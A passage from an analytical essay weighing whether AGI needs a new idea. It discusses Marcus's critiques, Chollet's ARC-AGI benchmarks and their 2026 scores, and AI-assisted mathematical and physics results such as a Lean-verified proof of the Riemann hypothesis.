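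Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed the usual test for this gap, which is whether a machine can walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. A machine that did this reliably in hundreds of homes would very likely have a good model of the physical world. LeCun's architecture may eventually pass the test, though larger video models may pass it first. His architecture would be a new method based on the same principles, since it still uses neural networks, gradient descent and prediction.

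### Symbols and causes

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that intelligence needs rules with variables that can stand for anything, and that neural networks need symbolic machinery to get them. In one early experiment, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. People who see such examples guess that the output is always the same as the input. Given an odd number, the networks still put a 0 at the end, because the unit responsible for the last digit had never had to produce anything else. They had learned a link between particular digits rather than the rule "for any *x*, give back *x*".

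Large language models copy unfamiliar strings easily, so Marcus now points to longer procedures. In 2025 researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks but failed almost completely with more, even when the researchers gave them the method. A stack of *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A solver that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake only 36% of the time. Most people would do no better without pencil and paper, but computer programs have solved the puzzle without errors for decades.

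A model that can run code avoids this problem by writing a short program that solves the puzzle for any reasonable number of disks. Proof checkers do a similar job in mathematics by testing whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules. These tools have the variables and rules that Marcus asked for, and in July 2025 he argued that such systems had vindicated the combination of networks and symbols he had long recommended. He has a good claim to have been right about the need for symbols, but engineers met that need by connecting networks to existing programming languages, which an incrementalist would also have recommended.

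The network still has to translate the problem into symbols, and the tools can't check whether the translation is correct. "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one. A proof checker will accept a valid proof about either meaning, even if the speaker intended the other. One could test how well models translate by inventing a long set of tax rules, having models and professional programmers turn it into code, and comparing their mistakes. If the models made no more mistakes than the programmers, it would be hard to see what symbolic ability the models still lacked.

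Marcus also complains that networks confuse causes with correlations. As in the earlier example of the two switches, we can't always learn which thing causes which by passive observation, but we can by experiment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl adds that even experiments can't answer some questions. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep ill every patient who would otherwise have recovered. The trial's results are the same in both cases, so we need an account of how the drug works to say what would have happened if a particular patient had been treated differently.

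Language models were trained on many such accounts. In a 2023 study, GPT-4 correctly identified which of two named quantities, such as altitude and temperature, influenced the other about 97% of the time. But in another study that year, which replaced the names with letters, models did little better than chance at working out causes from a list of correlations. Both studies came before reasoning models, so they are better evidence of where the ability came from than of how good it is now. A better test today would be to give a model an unfamiliar simulated system, with meaningless names and a limited number of experiments, and have it predict the effect of a change it hasn't tried.

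Much of that is engineering, since a model can choose experiments and pass the results to existing software for inferring causes. However, such software usually works from a list of variables someone has already drawn up. Doctors could not have found the cause of cholera from any amount of data on smells and social class, because the list also had to include something in the water. Thinking of such a missing variable is close to what Deutsch means by creating an explanation, and no tool yet does it for the model.

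## ARC-AGI as a test of the claim

Most of the tests proposed for these missing abilities have not been built. But in 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. He designed it to measure how well a system handles problems it couldn't have prepared for. Chollet thought AI systems were becoming more skilled without becoming more intelligent, and that training bigger models on more data wouldn't change this.

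In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the tests and holds an annual competition. ARC Prize launched the competition by declaring that "no one knows how to build AGI" and that the field should encourage new ideas. The competition was a bet on the moderate missing-insight claim, because it asked for working programs rather than a theory, although the declaration could be read as the strong claim. Chollet also thought that language models were a harmful distraction. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years.

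### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can buy it with enough practice data, or build it in by hand. Leaving out some weights, his formula for intelligence is the average over many tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

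Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is higher when practice reveals less about the test. Suppose two programs each start with 1 unit of relevant information and become equally good at a new game. If the first needs 1 more unit from practice and the second needs 99, the first is 50 times as intelligent at that game.

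Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because Chollet defines the quantities using the shortest program that solves a task, and no algorithm can find that program for every task. The puzzles are a practical substitute. Each has its own rule, and solvers need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that shapes can be symmetrical. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

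### Puzzles without words

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines, and the second is the same except that yellow fills every closed outline. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

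For years the results fitted Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much better model, scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were different.

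ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules, so people need about five minutes per puzzle. For instance, a small key in one corner might show which colour to give a shape with two holes. Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the o3 that OpenAI later released scored about 3%. But by June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

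ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, notice that touching a certain shape changes another one, and gradually work out what completes the level. Later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models, and 55 private ones for the competition.

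### Counting a player's actions

ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for the test only if at least two finished it. When the organisation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public set.

The scoring compares a system with people who were also playing for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle person's count, *h*, as the baseline. A system that completes the level in *a* actions scores

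(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. In a game with five levels, a system that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it had needed twice as many actions, it would score 10%.

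ARC Prize stops a system that uses more than five times the baseline on a level, so any completed level earns at least 4%. A total below 1% therefore means a model rarely got far beyond the first level.

This measure is narrower than Chollet's definition. It captures how much experience a system needs within a game, but leaves out everything the system learned in training, which his formula would count as priors wherever it was relevant. It also leaves out thinking. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can do any amount of computation between moves without losing points.

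### The scores of 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the March launch, scored 0.51%. Six months later an OpenAI model got an almost perfect score, but the test conditions had also changed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Memory between moves | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal harness | Semi-private | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
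| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal harness | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, with the model's own notes | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's memory features | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The 38.3% is OpenAI's own figure and is not directly comparable with the 7.8%, because the games were different. It is also unclear which set is harder, since the public games are easier according to the paper that introduced the test but harder according to ARC Prize's current testing policy.

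Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers no more than about $20 per game.

On 4 December ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition, whose entrants must publish their programs and run them offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. On ARC-AGI-3 the best team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, so the $700,000 prize for a perfect score went unclaimed. By then OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

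### What the harness added

ARC Prize had good reason to start with almost no harness, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and a harness can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. In one early trial, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a game by itself and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness had helped with a kind of game its builders could prepare for, and the test was supposed to rule out such preparation.

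But the minimal harness also discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens.

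These settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI already used them in its ordinary products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that a harness designed for the benchmark is off limits, while general settings available to every customer are fair. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

The episode shows the risk of inferring a missing ability from a low score. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and traced their failures to three systematic reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI examined similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol and found that much of it came from the lost memory. The models may also have had trouble seeing the games, since they receive each picture as thousands of numbers in text.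 *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize disagrees, because the Duke harness did so well on one game with the same kind of input.

Even so, most of the improvement between July and September came from the model. With little memory, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's memory features, it raised the score by 62 points, from 38.3% to 99.9%, though on different games. Adding those features to Astra raised its score by 37 points. More reasoning effort also made up for some of the missing memory. Astra's score with the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while its score with OpenAI's features was above 98% at both.

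Astra's parameters were the same after the last game as before the first. A defender of continual learning could raise this as an objection, but it shows that a system can learn to play an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person without changing its parameters, at least when the game takes a person only a few minutes.

### Whether it took a new idea

Chollet was right that making pretrained models larger would not be enough. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in 2026 the latest pretrained models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 when they couldn't reason before answering, and it credits reasoning at test time as the key innovation. If reasoning models count as a new method, the ARC-AGI-1 results are decent evidence for the moderate claim. An incrementalist would again say that reasoning models combined existing ideas with more computation.

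The later versions are less favourable to him. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argued that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving true generalisation, and called for new tests of how well systems explore unfamiliar environments and learn new skills. The foundation's 2026 paper went further, arguing that reasoning models work only where they already know enough about a subject and can check their answers exactly. The games do give exact feedback, because a player can see when a level is complete. But ARC Prize designed the semi-private games to be unlike anything in the training data, and Astra still solved nearly all of them. Either Astra can reason well beyond what it knows, or general knowledge covers far more unfamiliar problems than ARC Prize thought.

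One possible new idea is to have the model write down the rules of a game as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that does this, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model guesses the rules, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, revises it when a prediction fails, and then uses it to plan. This is quite close to what Deutsch calls conjecture and criticism. With Schema and no change to its parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. That score is inflated, because the designers could study those games and the system replayed any game on which it scored below 80, keeping the better result. Astra then did something similar without such a harness. ARC Prize observed it turning games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

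The old idea of guessing rules and testing them can be partly implemented without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that searches for short rules. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 each. That score is modest, but impressive for so little computation. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, the program scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which suggests that explicit rules and trained networks solve somewhat different puzzles.

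The best-documented competition entry points towards many small improvements. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to fit the permitted hardware, had independent agents write and test programs, and used another agent to revise their answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. The system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's. Frieder attributes these results to many complementary choices, which is almost exactly what the incremental view predicts.

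High scores may also come from training on imitations of the test. A laboratory can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions that pass a check. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the benchmark's colours correctly even though it had been given only numbers and nobody had mentioned ARC-AGI. Developers could invent practice games too. The private games make this harder but don't rule it out, and outsiders don't know everything that went into Astra's training.

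### A new test after each success

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but points out that the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Chollet reviewed this assessment before publication. The organisation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in early 2027. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 will test whether systems can create genuinely new ideas, which the organisers call the "invention gap".

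ARC Prize had announced beforehand that it would move the goalposts. The paper published with ARC-AGI-3 describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", and ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI. This is sound logic, because an AGI should pass every test that is easy for people. Failing one therefore shows that a system isn't an AGI, but passing one shows only that it doesn't have that particular weakness.

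The claim that AGI needs a new idea is different, because a success has to count against it if a failure would have counted in its favour. Let *M* be the claim that a new method is necessary. Then

P(M) = P(M | pass) × P(pass) + P(M | fail) × P(fail)

Suppose that in March 2026 someone gave *M* a probability of 60% and thought models had an even chance of passing ARC-AGI-3 within a year. If failure would have raised that probability to 75%, success must lower it to 45%. Someone who stays at 60% after Astra's score must also accept that the 0.51% score in March was not evidence for a missing idea.

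The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that a revision improves a theory, rather than merely protecting it, if it predicts something new and the prediction turns out to be right. By this standard the ARC-AGI series did fairly well at first, because each new version exposed a real weakness in models that had done well on the previous one. Some models still show this pattern. In October 2026 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although the choice of harness may explain part of the difference. The implied prediction that overcoming each weakness would take a new idea has done worse. The first version lasted five years, the second at most 15 months, and the third about five months.

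In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This is a much better standard than any single test, and the shrinking lifetimes of the ARC-AGI tests suggest that such tasks are becoming harder to find. ARC-AGI-4 could abandon this standard without anyone noticing if its tasks demanded a new idea in science or mathematics, because most people would fail them too. But if untrained members of the public can solve the new tasks in a few minutes and the best models can't, Chollet will have found another real gap between humans and AI.

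## Discoveries in mathematics and physics as evidence

Scientific discovery is a harder test of invention than any puzzle, because nobody knows the answer in advance. In September 2025 Sam Altman suggested such a test to David Deutsch. A future GPT-8 would have to work out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum physics, and explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. According to Windows Central's *GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*, Deutsch agreed that this would show the system was an AGI.

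The article objects that a system might solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. That wouldn't worry Deutsch, who thinks general intelligence is the ability to create explanations. A bigger difficulty is telling whether the system has succeeded. The quantum effects of gravity should become strong only at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest particle collider can reach, so physicists can't test the system's theory directly.

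Examiners would also have to check the system's story of its discovery against a record of its work, because a model trained on thousands of scientists' memoirs could write a convincing story whether or not it was true. The story matters to Deutsch because, as he says in The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story".

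According to Kanchwala, Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had predicted that the sun bends starlight, but his figure was half the correct one. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A system that explained Mercury's orbit and doubled Einstein's figure would have found something very like general relativity, even though nothing in its training data explained how to do so.

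Success would be very hard to dismiss, but failure would prove less, because the system might simply have had too little training data. Far less text survives from before 1912 than present models train on. If the examiners asked for a new theory of gravity, they would also be choosing the problem, and Deutsch considers that choice the main part of the work.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

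A chatbot has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Deutsch had earlier given as an example of something chatbots would never do. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to any number *n*, and the hypothesis implies that the error never gets much larger than √n. Up to a trillion, there are 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000, compared with a square root of one million.

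Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which limits the error to roughly n^(7/8). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the full hypothesis and a more general one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

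He gives one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers, and one of the proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point in some set, the set can contain at most ten points. You can detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but you can't differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for primes up to *X*. Alpöge thinks this would astonish other mathematicians.

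That sounds like a conjecture in Popper's sense. The evidence is mostly Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that sells Claude, but he gives both partners substantial credit.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof checker, instead of publishing a paper. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that it doesn't exploit a fault in Lean. For the last check, they used several independently written proof checkers.

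Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only 6.6% of the code is for the final argument about the Riemann hypothesis. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8%. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers, again working with Claude, published a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Jay estimates that this is equivalent to under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

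A readable explanation will take longer. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so only an explanation that people can follow is missing. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to produce one.

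### Guidance and brute force

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but denies that AGI has arrived. He argues that AGI wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months, as Claude did. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an impressive use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

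Marcus is right that the proof doesn't establish AGI, since it tests only a small range of human abilities. But needing a collaborator is weak evidence against general intelligence. Einstein needed his friend Marcel Grossmann to show him the geometry that general relativity depends on. Models can also do a good deal of mathematics without months of guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of the proof with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

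The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people use for many other jobs. Brute force is also a poor description of the year's other discoveries. In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

The conjecture is about polynomial formulas that move points around. For example, the formula that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse that is also made of polynomials, (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant, a number from calculus, measures how much a formula stretches or shrinks space near each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that a formula has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Refuting it requires a formula that meets this condition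 but sends two different points to the same place.

Checking such a formula takes a little algebra, but finding one is much harder. Three polynomials in three variables, of degree five at most, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 combinations. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found this one. The system must have had some way of telling promising formulas from hopeless ones, which may or may not count as insight.

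Two days after the announcement, Marcus also complained that the Riemann proof was 250,000 pages long and had produced no new techniques or concepts that he knew of. His complaint about length was out of date within three days. It is too early to judge his complaint about techniques and concepts, although the Lean and Mathlib communities already refer to the proof's "new ideas".

### Proof without understanding

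The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that AI has really solved such problems. They made this argument in September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. They think a real solution needs a proof that is both, and that OpenAI had supplied only an answer.

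Some mathematicians have a related practical worry. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution might spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. People work on famous problems partly for what they learn by trying to solve them, and an unreadable solution could remove their reason to try without teaching them anything.

Some mathematics done with AI is readable, though. Anyone who knows some calculus can check the Jacobian counterexample. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written on the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. The best digested was a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Next was a Navier–Stokes proof that was readable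 in principle but needed more work, and the Riemann proof came last.

De Toffoli and Duede write that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the key ideas that made it true. A proof was therefore good evidence that its author understood something. A machine-made proof or explanation may not be. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. An examiner running Altman's test should therefore be wary of the explanation that comes with a discovery.

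However, their standard depends on what readers can follow. If a number theorist publishes a clear account of the Riemann proof in 2029, Claude will apparently then count as having solved the problem, without having done anything more. A proof can also be written by a person for other people and still fail. On 20 November the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

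We could test whether a model understands its proof in much the same way we test students. We could ask it to teach the main idea to number theorists who haven't seen it, then see whether they can use the idea on another problem. We could also give the model a related problem where the original method fails and see whether it can identify what to change.

### A problem named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, interprets the proof very differently from Marcus. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more than any other mathematical problem, as a warning sign of dangerous AI. With earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

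This is a good argument. Suppose there are 1,000 well-known open problems and AI can solve 2% of them. The chance that it can solve one particular problem, chosen beforehand, is only 2%, but its developers will announce the 20 successes and say little about the other 980, so it will look as though AI can solve almost anything. The Riemann proof is therefore much stronger evidence of broad mathematical ability than another success from a long list. It was also a surprise. Yudkowsky notes that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, though Mowshowitz points out that many of them rarely update their forecasts.

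The computer scientist Aaronson jokingly puts "stochastic parrots" next to the most famous theorem of the age in his title. The phrase dates from 2021 and describes language models that supposedly string words together without any grasp of meaning. A proof checker such as Lean can only reject bad proofs. Something has to produce a good one, and strings of plausible symbols would practically never pass. Defenders of the phrase therefore can't explain the result, as they might try to, by saying that Lean threw out the nonsense.

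Even if models can only recombine what they have stored, as is commonly claimed, the Riemann proof suggests that this doesn't limit them much, at least in mathematics. Every proof in Lean recombines definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can "definitely test", including improving AI itself. Marcus says that medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which people wrote over many years. They more or less agree that these methods work where a machine can check the answer, but they disagree about how many important problems have answers that a machine can check.

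### Quantum gravity without a checker

Five days after the Riemann announcement, the Stanford physicist Chandrasekaran posted a paper claiming to provide a quantum theory of gravity, and thanked GPT-6 Astra for its help. Altman shared the paper. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replies that it "doesn't even come close".

The paper starts from Einstein's theory and turns its quantities into quantum operators, an approach that ran into serious trouble in the 1980s. One difficulty is that the order in which quantum operators are multiplied matters, whereas 2 × 3 equals 3 × 2. A single classical theory can therefore lead to several different quantum ones, with no way to tell which is right. Oppenheim asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper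 solves one minor obstacle with a standard trick, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven.

Oppenheim says he hasn't checked every detail of the agents' work, and he favours a rival theory. But he also raises specific objections. One is that the paper's calculation of a black hole's entropy relies on the claim that a region of spacetime has a finite number of independent quantum states, and the proof of that claim assumes its conclusion. Lean would have rejected a circular proof immediately. No comparable checker exists for physical theories, which also have to describe the real world.

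Checking seems to matter a great deal even within mathematics. Aaronson observed in November that several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed retracting, but so far none with one had. A model with a checker can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, because the checker rejects its incorrect attempts.

### Calculations and research

Results on physics problems with definite answers have been much like those in mathematics. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected 50 such problems from colleagues who had solved them but never published the solutions, so no model could have memorised them. Each would take a leading physicist about a day. His paper, *TheoPhysEval* (2026), describes giving AI agents the tools they would have in ordinary use.

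*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 60% of the problems in September. GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90%. When Raju's team showed it the official solutions to the rest, it correctly identified several of them as wrong. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, at less than $3 per correct answer. Raju has no plans for a second version of the problem set, and told Kagan-Kans that the field had "hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do".

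*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests AI agents on whole research projects, using 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. An agent has to read the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper, and it must pass automatic tests and meet experts' criteria. The best of the 26 configurations tested succeeded in only 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since an agent has to meet every requirement and small chances of failure add up. But a review of the agents' work found that their main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition. They usually had the necessary physics knowledge and could carry out the steps.

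Researchers often call this sort of intuition "taste", meaning a sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested it in *TASTE* with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on which proposal they preferred in each pair, and the team kept only the pairs on which these researchers felt confident. Another researcher would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the model was clearly worse than the researchers and perhaps no better than chance. Sarah Wang (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and a third below it.

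Taste has several parts, however, and models are bad at only some of them. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a slightly different weakness. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published in 2026. The models found the same general directions as human researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches. This difference isn't itself a fault, since original proposals should differ from other work, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI judged the AI proposals less likely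 to succeed, and gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects follow. The gap could widen even while models improve at both kinds of task, if they improve faster at verifiable ones. It is also easy to overlook, because even *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a collection of 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, includes only those whose solutions people can check fairly clearly.

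The gap has an obvious explanation in how developers train models. A program can grade millions of attempted proofs in a training run, but a researcher who chooses a topic may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice, and colleagues may still disagree. Scientists nevertheless develop decent taste in topics after a few dozen projects. This looks like another case of people learning from far less data than models need.

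### Which positions the results weaken

These discoveries weaken the strong missing-insight claim more than any other. Nobody had a new theory of intelligence in November 2026, yet a machine contributed central ideas to the Riemann proof. Deutsch can reply that Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to solve since he was a student, and that Claude only helped him to solve it. That reply is consistent with Deutsch's other views, but it concedes that a machine can find the key step in a famous proof, which most people who believed that machines couldn't create explanations would have denied.

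The incremental view has held up very well wherever a machine can check the answer. It also predicts that judgement should improve as models do, perhaps after developers collect more expert opinions to train on. The results on designing experiments fit that prediction. Wang's results don't, because newer models are much better at mathematics but no better at judging proposals. One small benchmark isn't enough to settle the matter, especially when its answer key consists of opinions.

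A more specific version of the moderate claim remains defensible, that AGI needs a new way of learning from feedback that is slow, scarce and disputed. The claim will lose much of its support from science if models come to judge research proposals as well as experts do without such a method. If they instead keep proving harder theorems while their judgement of research stays close to chance, it will be hard to attribute that poor judgement to a shortage of computing power.

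## Measuring the pace of progress

Sarma and colleagues note that the best models often score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years of release. A benchmark that is useful for so short a time can't show whether an ability such as judgement is improving slowly or not at all. Researchers therefore also track the length of the tasks that models can do, how well the underlying network predicts text, and an index that combines many benchmarks.

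### One scale for many tests

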